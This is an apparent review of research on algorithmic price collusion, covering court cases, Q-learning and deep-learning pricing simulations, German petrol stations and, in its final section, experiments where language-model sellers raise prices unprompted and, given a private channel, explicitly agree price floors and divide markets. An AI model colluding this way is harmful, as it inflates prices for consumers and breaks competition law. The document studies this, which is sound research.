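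In the United States, the leading cases concern competitors that share pricing software. On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino-hotels fixed room rates through a common pricing program. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas hotels and software from the same company. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes an arguable split between the two courts. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the difference to the facts alleged, because the Atlantic City complaint adequately claimed that the software used rivals' confidential data. The Third Circuit made no finding about how the software works. In November 2025, the Department of Justice settled with RealPage, which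 makes rent-setting software. *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the company must stop sharing competitively sensitive rental information among landlords. New York has passed a law aimed at such software, but Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that an injunction blocks its enforcement and that the state has asked the court to lift it. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in the *Eturas* case of 2016 that travel agencies using a shared booking platform could be liable for a concerted practice if they knew of and accepted its automatic cap on discounts. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* notes that this holds even without a formal agreement among them. In all these disputes, companies had chosen a common tool or platform, which two agents don't need in order to learn to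 charge 7.5 from public prices.

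## How Q-learning agents come to charge high prices

Q-learning is the standard algorithm in research on whether pricing agents can learn to collude without exchanging messages. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989 for problems with a single learner. Unlike the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it estimates an action's value separately for each situation and counts later rewards as well as immediate ones.

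### One cell at a time

Suppose that in the market where A and B each pay 3 for a unit and the competitive price is 6, the sellers can charge only 6 or 7. If both charge 6, each earns 18 a round. If both charge 7, each earns 20. If their prices differ, the seller charging 6 earns 21 and the one charging 7 earns 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in a single round each seller earns more by charging 6 whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both charge 7.

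A's Q-table has a row for each situation and a column for each price. If A remembers only last round's prices, there are four situations, so the table has eight cells. Each cell estimates the total profit A will make, with later profit discounted, if it charges that price now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After every round, A updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

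| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | the situation before A chooses | both charged 7 last round |
| a | the price A chooses | 6 |
| Q(s, a) | A's present estimate for that choice | 202 |
| π | A's profit this round | 21 |
| s′ | the situation that results | A charged 6, B charged 7 |
| max Q(s′, a′) | the highest estimate in the row for s′ | 198 |
| δ | the weight on profit one round later | 0.9 |
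| α | the learning rate, or how far the estimate moves | 0.1 |

The new estimate is 0.9 × 202 + 0.1 × (21 + 0.9 × 198), or 201.72. It falls even though 21 is the most A can earn in a round, because undercutting leads to a situation that A values at only 198. If A's estimate for staying at 7 is 200 and nothing else changes, A has to undercut 12 times before it prefers to stay, so Q-learning is slow even with a table of eight cells.

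If an agent always chose the price with the highest estimate, it might never correct errors in its other estimates. So with probability ε, the agent charges a random price instead. Researchers usually start with a high ε and lower it over time.

Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning agent in a world with fixed rules will find the best strategy. There is no such guarantee for two agents that learn from each other, so researchers run simulations and examine what the agents have learned.

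### From quantities to prices

The early simulations used Cournot markets, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Sellers in these markets collude by producing less. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found that Q-learning firms generally learned to collude even when they had no way to punish one another, though usually not fully.

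Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that a firm with no memory can't punish a rival, and a firm that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment. Yet in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, such firms held back their output even more than the others did. They may have failed to learn what was best for them.

Calvano and colleagues therefore set out to examine the strategies behind the prices as well as the prices themselves. In their main market, two sellers offer similar products, and each unit costs 1. When the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

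e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is about 1.92. If both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

The agents could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. They remembered both prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations and 3,375 cells in each agent's table. The weight on profit one round later was 0.95. The probability that an agent charged a random price started at 100% and shrank as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, α was 0.15 and β was 0.000004, so the probability was still 67% after 100,000 rounds and fell below 2% only after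 about a million.

The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million rounds.

The average profit gain, which is 0 under competition and 1 under joint monopoly, was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination. In the closely analysed experiment it was 0.85. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of the sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two rounds.

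Adding sellers lowered the gain without removing it.

| Sellers | Cells in each agent's table | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 0.85 |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 0.64 |
| 4 | over 750,000 | 0.56 |

Part of the drop occurred because the agents had larger tables to explore but no extra time to do so. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the gain rose to about 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Some later groups of three or four people, however, did about as well as the algorithms.

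### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of agents that had finished learning and forced one to undercut the other for a single round, usually at the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent kept following its learned strategy, and the undercutting agent returned to its own in the next round.

When one agent undercut the other, the rival on average cut its own price sharply in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting agent earned less profit than if it had not cut its price. In sessions where both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, and the undercutting agent lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

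After a small forced price cut, the undercutting agent lowered its price further in the next round, even though its rival's last price was still high. A system that was simply drifting back to its earlier prices wouldn't do this. The further cut makes sense if the agent's Q-table already reflects the price war that follows a cut.

The punishment was fairly mild, since prices stayed well above the competitive level throughout. It was also never permanent, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the agents' random prices. Sooner or later one agent undercuts the other by accident, and if punishment were permanent, both would then be stuck at low prices until further random prices happened to free them.

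### How two learners can get there

The market with only two prices shows how such a strategy can arise. At the start, B's prices are random, so nothing A does today affects what B charges tomorrow. Against a random rival, A earns 19.5 on average by charging 6 and 18 by charging 7. The low price looks better in every situation, so both agents learn to prefer it.

As random prices become rarer, each agent more often charges the price ranked highest in its table for last round's prices. A's price today then affects B's price tomorrow, and A's table can record this effect because it has a separate row for each pair of prices.

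Occasionally, random choices lead both agents to charge 7 in the same round. Each earns 20, more than the 18 each earns when both charge 6, so each raises its estimate for 7 in the row it used that round. If 7 also comes to have the highest estimate in both agents' rows for the case where both have just charged 7, they keep charging 7.

How long both agents keep charging 7 depends on what happens when one of them tries 6. If A tries 6 and B stays at 7, A's estimate of the value of undercutting rises, A starts to undercut regularly, and the high price doesn't last. If B also drops to 6, A's estimate falls towards a value below that of staying at 7, as in the worked update, and the high price continues. B can match A's price without intending to punish it. If B has learned that A tends to stay at 6 for another round after undercutting, B earns 18 by matching and only 16 by staying at 7.

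One strategy that can survive this process is to charge 7 if the two prices matched last round and 6 if they didn't. If both agents follow this strategy, the true values in A's table are as follows:

| Last round's prices (A, B) | Value of charging 6 | Value of charging 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 199.2 | 200 |
| 6, 7 | 198 | 194.2 |
| 7, 6 | 198 | 194.2 |
| 6, 6 | 199.2 | 200 |

Neither agent can gain by choosing differently in any row. If A undercuts when both charge 7, it gains 1 in that round. Both agents then charge 6 for a round, which costs A 2 compared with staying at 7, and then return to 7. The real tables are much larger and prices recover more slowly, but the pattern of a cut, a joint drop and a recovery is the same.

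This account explains how the strategy can emerge but does not prove that it will. Calvano and colleagues considered two such learners too difficult to analyze mathematically, and they found that the details of the strategies depended on each pair's history. However, they also found that in 92% of sessions, the agents returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of past prices.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

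In a real market, a million rounds of one hour each would take about 114 years. Shorter rounds help only up to a point because, as Frick notes, customers have to react to a new price before the agent can learn from its profit.

Calvano and colleagues have two replies. The agents begin to raise their profits long before their strategies settle, although the early gains are small. A company could also train its agent in a simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time, before letting it set real prices. But an agent trained this way has learned to deal with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and switched off the random prices, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The agents then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so the training helped, but it didn't produce immediate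 collusion.

Another reply is that better algorithms learn faster. Calvano and colleagues suspected this, and Frick tested it in their market by replacing Q-learning with soft actor-critic, which uses two neural networks. The critic network estimates how much each price is worth after any pair of past prices, and the actor network sets the price. Because the networks replace Q-learning's table, the agents can charge any price within a range, and each result also changes the estimates for similar prices. The agents also learn how much to experiment in each situation instead of following a fixed schedule.

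In Frick's simulations, some pairs of agents learned within about 50,000 rounds to keep prices high and punish price cuts. That is a twentieth of the time Q-learning needed, but still almost six years if prices are set hourly. In the successful runs, the rival punished a cut for one round, and then both agents gradually raised their prices again. In one run that Frick mapped in full, the agents returned to high prices after small cuts, but after large ones they settled at a second resting point near the competitive price.

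The gain in speed came with much weaker collusion. The profit gain averaged about 0.3 across 100 runs and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, while two sellers choosing prices at random would have reached 0.4. The 36% of forced cuts that turned out to be unprofitable may also overstate how often agents learned to punish, because the share was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller gains little by undercutting a price that is already low, so some agents would pass the test without having learned to punish. The price wars and recoveries are better evidence of learned punishment, but they come only from the runs that passed.

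Faster learning doesn't always favour collusion. Frick cites work by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose agents knew enough economics to work out what every possible price would have earned, not just the one they chose. Those agents learned much faster and typically settled at the competitive price. Frick's agents had no such knowledge, so Frick's result shows that an algorithm can speed up learning without eliminating high prices, at least in some runs.

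### Strategy or poor exploration?

A different objection, associated with the economists Abada and Lambin, is that the agents may charge high prices because poor exploration kept them from learning how profitable undercutting is.

Calvano and colleagues checked whether ignorance alone kept the agents' prices high. In the closely analysed experiment, about half the sessions ended with each agent playing a best reply to the other. In the rest, the agents came close, and across all sessions, not playing the best reply lost them only 0.2% of their profit on average. More exploration made best replies more common, and the profit gain tended to be highest when the agents explored extensively and learned slowly. If ignorance alone had kept prices high, more exploration should have lowered them.

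Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that collusion needs. When the agents had no memory, the profit gain was small. When the weight on the next round's profit fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the spacing of the allowed prices. At still lower weights the gain rose slightly again, which theory doesn't predict. They attribute this to a side effect of the update rule, in which a lower weight on future profit also makes new results count for more and so disrupts learning. Some of the high prices in these simulations can therefore be mistakes, but not enough to explain a gain of 0.85.

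The forced-deviation test also has a weakness, because a seller may have good reason to respond to a price cut even if it has no strategy of punishment. If sellers in the earlier market with a competitive price of 6 can charge any price, B's best reply is 6.375 when A charges 7.5, and about 6.09 when A charges 6.375. A's cut from 7.5 to 6.375 therefore lowers B's best price for that single round by about 0.28, and only a larger reaction suggests punishment.

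In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) subtracted this ordinary reaction. They used the same kind of market and the same update rule, but their agents explored for a much shorter time and distinguished only four bands of past prices. When the rival could see the price cut, the ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of what would otherwise have counted as punishment. After the correction, their main test for learned punishment was inconclusive.

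Prices also rose in a version where the agents couldn't see each other's prices or exchange messages, which makes punishment impossible. Arslan and colleagues consider an explanation called spontaneous coupling. When one agent tries a high price, its rival earns more in that round and raises its estimate for whatever price it charged itself. If the same two agents keep meeting, their estimates can drift upwards together without either agent reacting to the other. Only about half of the predictions they derived from this idea were in the right direction, so it remains only a possible explanation.

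These results don't overturn those of Calvano and colleagues. The runs lasted 8,000 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands, and agents with so little practice are more likely to end up with high prices by mistake. A plain best reply also fits the reactions Calvano and colleagues observed poorly, because it would go lower after a large cut than after a small one, whereas their agents responded to both similarly. But the correction matters for other uses of the test, since a fall in the rival's price is not enough to show punishment.

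Frick gives an example of high prices without a strategy. Agents using another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit gain above 0.8 in around 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A rival that learned to undercut them could have exploited this indefinitely.

### What if the sellers use different algorithms?

In their main experiments, Calvano and colleagues had both sellers use Q-learning with the same settings. They acknowledge that this may make coordination easier, and they leave mixing different algorithms to later research. Even agents with identical settings lost most of their extra profit when paired with agents they had not trained with, which shows that the learned strategies were specific to the training partner.

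A company also chooses its algorithm, and it may not want the same one as its rival. According to Frick's summary, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) treats this choice as a game. If company B uses Q-learning, company A may earn more with software that exploits B while B is still experimenting. Two companies that both adopt Q-learning would then not be in equilibrium, even if their agents would eventually collude successfully.

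Calvano and colleagues found that once the agents had finished learning, each played close to its best reply to the other, which left little to exploit. They did not settle whether a rival could exploit an agent that is still learning, which is den Boer and colleagues' concern. Frick replies that, by den Boer and colleagues' own analysis, learning algorithms can be an equilibrium choice if the company is patient or the algorithm learns fast enough. Faster algorithms therefore weaken this objection as well as the one about speed. But Frick's agents also shared one algorithm, and the simulations begin after both companies have chosen it, so they do not test that choice.

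## Which algorithms, markets and partners produce collusion

Calvano and colleagues found high prices with one algorithm, in one kind of market, among sellers that faced the same rivals in every round. Later studies changed the algorithm, the market or the rivals, and several found competitive prices instead.

### Neural networks instead of a table

Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, which can also estimate values for situations the agent has never met. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares Q-learning with two deep algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores past rounds and learns from random samples of them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of charging each price, in small steps. Two sellers using the same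 algorithm chose among 15 prices, for a million rounds with Q-learning and 100,000 with DQN or PPO. The table gives the approximate profit gain over 20 runs.

| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products, as in Calvano and colleagues' study | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller gets every customer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, but each seller has limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

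Some of these gains may arise because sellers can only choose from a fixed list of prices. When the cheaper seller gets every customer and a unit costs nothing to supply, the competitive price is 0. But if the 15 prices are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, both sellers charging 1/14 is also an equilibrium, because a seller that cuts its price to 0 earns nothing. The profit gain at that price is 0.27. With limited capacity, a seller that undercuts can't serve everyone it attracts, so both charging 2/14 is also an equilibrium, with a profit gain of 0.49. DQN's gain of 0.3 in these two markets is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

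Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learning settles on high prices because it updates after every round, so a run of similar rounds reinforces whatever the agents are doing. DQN learns from random samples of stored rounds, which break up such runs. The paper doesn't test this interpretation. One possible test would be to run DQN without the stored rounds.

Other results for the same algorithms conflict with theirs. Frick's PPO agents reached a profit gain above 0.8 in the first of these markets. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports PPO and DQN sellers charging more than the competitive price. An earlier paper by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found collusion with every algorithm tested in the market with limited capacity. Training time may explain part of the disagreement over PPO. Frick's agents had played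 only about 5,000 rounds, and their unconditionally high prices might not last for 100,000, because a rival would have time to discover that undercutting is profitable. Running Frick's version for longer would test this.

Deng and colleagues also matched trained Q-learning agents against DQN or PPO newcomers. The Q-learners kept charging around 1.8, while the newcomers settled at about 1.6 and took most of the profit. The researchers conclude that advanced algorithms reduce the risk of collusion. But both prices were above the competitive price of 1.47, and the researchers had switched off the Q-learners' learning, so those agents could not adapt to being undercut.

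Different settings can disrupt collusion even between two Q-learners. When one had a learning rate of 0.5 and the other 0.01, the faster learner charged less and earned more. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) likewise reports that collusion between simple learners depends heavily on their settings matching.

### How much the agents remember

The effect of memory is easy to see when firms compete on quantity. Suppose two firms each produce between 0 and 9 units, a unit costs 1, and the price is 10 minus their total output. In the competitive outcome, each firm produces 3 units and earns 9. As a joint monopoly, they would produce 4.5 units in total and earn 10.125 each. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Q-learners without memory ended up producing 2.95 units and earning 9.1 on average, a profit gain of about 0.1.

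Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games*, proved that policy-gradient learners reach the competitive outcome from any starting point if there are two firms, or if the price falls in a straight line as output rises. These learners shift their average output in whichever direction raises expected profit. They see only their own rewards and remember nothing, so they can't punish a rival.

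The theoretical results change when learners have memory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises work by Possnig, which finds that actor-critic learners in quantity competition have some chance of settling on collusion when they base their choices on more than the last price. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that, in the long run, the degree of collusion implied by the agents' own beliefs never falls as their memory gets longer. Some learning settings make collusion inevitable when agents have long memory and enough patience, and there is little noise.

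Deng and colleagues found the opposite in their price simulations, where prices fell as Q-learners' memory grew from one round to three, though they stayed above the competitive level. The agents with longer memory probably had too few rounds to learn. Remembering both sellers' prices for one round gives 225 possible situations, but remembering them for three gives more than 11 million, and an agent can't visit even a tenth of those in a million rounds. The theorem describes the eventual outcome of learning, while these agents were still at an early stage.

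### High prices without threats

Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners restricted output even though they had no memory, which neither punishment nor the results above can explain. Xu and Zhao (2024) studied this puzzle in price competition in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*. They proved that if memoryless Q-learners keep experimenting, but rarely enough, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run. Their simulations also reached the competitive outcome, but the time needed grows extremely fast as the learners give more weight to future profit.

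The delay comes from the part of the update rule that adds expected future profit. If the best price has an estimate of 100 and the weight on the future is 0.95, the estimate for a price that earns only 1 moves towards 1 + 0.95 × 100, or 96. Random trials therefore make poor prices look almost as good as the best one. An agent that undercuts its rival with such a price earns too little to justify the estimate, so the estimate drops and both agents go back to high prices. Each episode corrects some errors, but further random trials bring them back. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from trying unprofitable prices, the market became competitive within a manageable time.

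High prices can also arise when neither seller makes such a mistake. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as the best fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses a strategy that does well against it.

Suppose that customers will pay up to 1, supply costs nothing and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller charges 1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise picks a random price between 0.37 and 1, so that its price is above any level p in that range with probability 0.37/p. The first seller wins 74% of the time if it charges 0.5 and 41% of the time if it charges 0.9, and earns 0.37 on average either way. A tiny adjustment to the second seller's prices therefore makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The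 first seller then sells in the 37% of rounds when its rival charges 1, and the rival sells in the rest. Each earns about 0.37, and customers pay 0.74 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

The second seller in this example never reacts to anything, so it can't threaten its rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a fixed random strategy of this kind can be an equilibrium if the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret condition. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not prevent this outcome. But the result depends on the second seller choosing a different kind of strategy from the first seller's. When both sellers use common no-regret algorithms in this market, prices become competitive.

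### Turns, auctions and uncertain demand

Timo Klein had two Q-learning sellers set prices in turn, so that each price stayed in place while the rival responded, and they also learned to collude. Frick reports preliminary runs with soft actor-critic agents in which taking turns raised profit gains and made high prices more likely to be mutual best replies. Taking turns may help because an agent can always tell which of its prices the rival is answering. Collusion may be harder for sellers that differ from one another. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, argues that communication can be important for coordinating on a collusive strategy, and that price signals alone are unlikely to be enough when sellers disagree about the terms.

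In auctions, bidders collude by bidding low, and the payment rule can affect whether they do. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learners colluded when the winner paid its own bid but bid competitively when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Suppose a contract is worth 10 to each of two bidders and both bid 2, for an average gain of 4 each. If the winner pays its own bid, raising the bid to 3 earns 7, but raising it to 8 earns only 2. If the winner pays the loser's bid, any higher bid earns 8, so an agent learns from every random trial of a higher bid that outbidding is more profitable. This fits Xu and Zhao's explanation that the agents' experiments determine how fast they reach the competitive outcome.

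A second-price rule doesn't always prevent collusion. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two learners bid for pollution permits in five successive lots, under a rule that works like a second-price auction when there is a single lot. Both learners could see how many permits each held. In a sample run, both learned to bid zero for the first lot and let a random draw decide the winner. In a second set-up, the learners competed, usually by bidding equal amounts.

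Uncertain demand makes a price cut harder to recognise. In the earlier market, a seller charging p against a rival's p' sells 12 − 2p + p' units. If both charge 7.5, each sells 4.5 units. If the rival cuts its price to 6.375, the other's sales fall to about 3.4. A seller that can't see the rival's price can't tell this drop from weak demand, so it will sometimes punish a rival that kept its price or leave a real cut unpunished. These mistakes should make collusion harder, but Xu and Zhao cite a 2021 study in which Calvano and colleagues' learners colluded under imperfect monitoring. They also cite work by Colliard and colleagues in which extra uncertainty made it harder for agents to learn the competitive price, so noise can weaken punishment and still leave prices high.

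In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), DQN and PPO sellers with limited stock and a fixed selling season learned to lower their prices after a rival did, according to the overview in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023). They did so even though a fixed end to the season should also discourage collusion, because nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day.

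Adding sellers reduced collusion in Frick's simulations, as it did in Calvano and colleagues'. The average profit gain fell from about 0.30 with two sellers to 0.25 with three, and the share of forced price cuts that were unprofitable fell from 36% to 30%. With four sellers, effective punishment took about 100,000 rounds to emerge instead of 50,000.

### One partner or several

In almost all of these simulations, the same agents meet from start to finish. Arslan and colleagues tested whether this matters by running 16 two-seller markets in parallel with four agents, A, B, C and D. In the fixed version, A always met B and C always met D. In the shuffled version, the software re-paired the agents after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table effectively set its prices.

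The researchers ran both versions with rival prices visible and hidden, and with and without messages. They repeated each of the eight combinations from five sets of starting values, for a total of 40 runs. Before the first run, they registered a prediction that fixed partners would earn more.

The prediction held in all 20 pairs of matching runs. The table shows how much higher the profit gain was with fixed partners than with shuffled ones.

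| Rival's prices | Average over training | After 8,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hidden | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Both together | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The registered result is the overall average of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. The researchers separated visible from hidden prices only afterwards. With visible prices, the difference at the end was not distinguishable from zero, so fixed partners may mainly have raised prices sooner. With hidden prices, profit gain averaged 0.53 over training for fixed partners and 0.23 for shuffled ones. Both started at 0.39, so the gap arose partly because shuffling lowered profits.

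A plain Q-learning table without the language model produced a similar difference. The difference vanished with only two agents, where shuffling returned each to the same partner. Arslan and colleagues also tested agents with several permanent partners. Compared with full shuffling, one permanent partner raised the profit gain by 0.23, while about three raised it by only 0.05, an effect that could be zero. Meeting a single rival therefore seems to matter more than how long a pairing lasts.

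Spontaneous coupling, in which two learners' estimates rise together without either reacting to the other, would explain this. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how it works in a prisoner's dilemma. While both agents cooperate, each learns what cooperation earns against a cooperating partner. Because they rarely experiment, neither learns what cooperation earns against a defector, so both overvalue it. Shuffling would interrupt this, since an agent that has just done well with a high price next meets a rival that may charge a low one. But an agent with several rivals might instead learn the best reply to their average behaviour, which would also lower prices. Arslan and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

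When prices were hidden, a sizeable price cut would have raised profits immediately and drawn no response in 80% of the tests of fixed partners. A regulator who looked only for punishment of price cuts would miss these high prices.

Deng and colleagues, however, found that hiding prices brought Q-learners that remembered one or two rounds close to the competitive price. Their sellers had permanent partners and trained for a million rounds. Arslan and colleagues also ran the plain Q-learning table for a million rounds with hidden prices and fixed partners, but their agents ended with a profit gain of about 0.68. One possible reason for this direct conflict is how much the agents experimented. In Arslan and colleagues' main runs, the chance of a random price starts at 30% and falls to about 0.25% by round 8,000. If the longer runs followed the same schedule, the agents spent nearly all of the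 million rounds without experimenting, and Xu and Zhao prove that memoryless learners can then stay at any shared price forever. In Arslan and colleagues' shorter runs, a permanent minimum of experimentation reduced the effect of fixed partners, but the reduction was too small to be conclusive.

### German petrol stations

An online marketplace that pairs sellers with buyers or with one another could change the pairings, but two petrol stations on the same road are permanent partners. Petrol stations also post their prices in public, and many in Germany began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied what happened to their margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. Deng and colleagues cite an average increase of 9%. Frick reports a more informative comparison, in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the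 software but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The increase took a couple of years to develop.

Software that only estimated demand better should also have helped a firm that adopted it alone, so the comparison suggests that interaction between the programs matters. It doesn't show how they interacted. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or their estimates might have risen together without any punishment.

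Speed alone is another possible explanation for higher prices. Arslan and colleagues cite a finding by Brown and MacKay that fast, reactive pricing can raise prices even when sellers compete. In the market with a competitive price of 6, suppose B's software always charges the best single-round reply to A's price p, which is (18 + p)/4. If A takes this into account, its best price is about 6.21, and B then charges about 6.05. Both sellers charge and earn more without either punishing the other. In this simple form, one fast seller is enough to raise prices. That fits the German comparison poorly, though an effect this small would be hard to detect at real stations.

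Stations also choose when to adopt the software, and if neighbours tended to do so when local competition was already weakening, margins would have risen anyway. The slow rise in margins is consistent with software learning gradually, but Frick notes that people in petrol markets have taken about as long to learn to collude. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the programs' rules, or a way to make one station cut its price and compare its neighbour's response with an ordinary best reply.

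### When learning agents collude

The claim that learning agents collude is best supported for two patient Q-learners that remember the last prices and train together for a long time. It fails for memoryless policy-gradient learners in the quantity markets that Shi and Zhang analysed, and for learners that update the value of every price each round. The evidence on deep algorithms is too inconsistent to support a general claim. The conclusion also depends on whether "collude" means high prices or learned punishment, because many of the high prices in these studies do not require punishment.

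This distinction affects which remedies work. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward based on how differently it chooses after its rival cooperates and after its rival defects. This substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners in both price and quantity competition. The penalty discourages threats, but it does not affect a seller whose prices never depended on its rival's.

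A researcher who builds such a simulation therefore influences the answer through choices that may look like technical details.

| Design choice | Likely effect on prices | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rematch agents among several partners | lower | with visible prices, the effect may fade with training |
| Hide rivals' prices | prevents direct punishment, but prices may stay high | the two main studies disagree |
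| End experimentation early | high prices persist | agents with memory may need experiments to learn punishment |
| Update the value of every price each round | lower | the agent must know or estimate what other prices would have earned |
| Add sellers | lower | larger tables also need more training |
| Use different algorithms or learning rates | often lower for one seller | the other seller may keep its price high |

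Suppose a researcher permanently pairs two copies of an agent, shows them each other's prices and finds collusion. Running the same agents with four sellers rematched at random would show how much of the result depends on the pairing. If prices still stay high, forcing a seller to cut its price can show whether punishment keeps them high. The researcher still needs to search separately for profitable price cuts, because that search can detect prices that are high even though no seller punishes undercutting.

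## Price agreements between language-model agents

The Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' market took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. Language-model agents are trained on text about cartels, price wars and competition law, so an agent can propose a price floor in its first message. The agent can also argue, offer something in return or threaten to retaliate if a rival hesitates. Slow trial and error therefore can't explain a price rise that happens within three rounds.

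Language-model agents, unlike Q-learning agents, leave a written record. When one agent proposes a price and another accepts it, their messages are evidence of explicit collusion. The agents' private reasoning is less reliable evidence because it may leave out what drove a choice.

### High prices without messages

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running on GPT-4 into a two-seller market like Calvano and colleagues'. Each round, an agent read its instructions, recent prices and profits, and its own notes, and then set a price. The agents couldn't send each other messages. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level in runs of only 300 rounds.

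The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, one telling the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability and the other reminding it that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were lower with the reminder. An analysis of the agents' written plans suggested that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. A company could therefore raise its prices by changing a harmless-looking sentence in instructions that contain no request to collude.

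Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, looked for collusion in which sellers divide up a market instead of fixing a price. Their agents decided how much of several products to produce, and each came to dominate one product without being told to specialise. Jain and Kiran found a similar result with two Gemini firms, and in both studies competition alone might have produced the split.

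Both 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old. They showed that language-model sellers could reach such outcomes without being told to, but not how often current models would.

### A private channel and a public list

Anthropic tested newer models in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. Every seller paid the same wholesale price, 10, and tried to maximize its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One agent wrote that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and proposed dividing the market by coordinating "who covers which niches". By the third round, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors.

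Such an agreement should be harder to keep with more sellers. Suppose that customers always buy from the cheapest seller and split equally when prices match. If n sellers all charge the agreed price, each earns 1/n of the total profit. A seller that goes a cent lower takes nearly all of it for one round. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, nobody earns anything afterwards. By the usual condition for repeated cooperation, a seller should keep to the agreement only if the weight it puts on profit one round later is at least

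1 − 1/n.

That is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Messages don't change this condition, since nothing forces a seller to keep its word. But they let the sellers agree on one of the many prices they could sustain, whereas learning agents have to find one by chance. Anthropic doesn't report whether its groups of eight kept to their price floors as well as its groups of three did, so the experiment doesn't test the formula.

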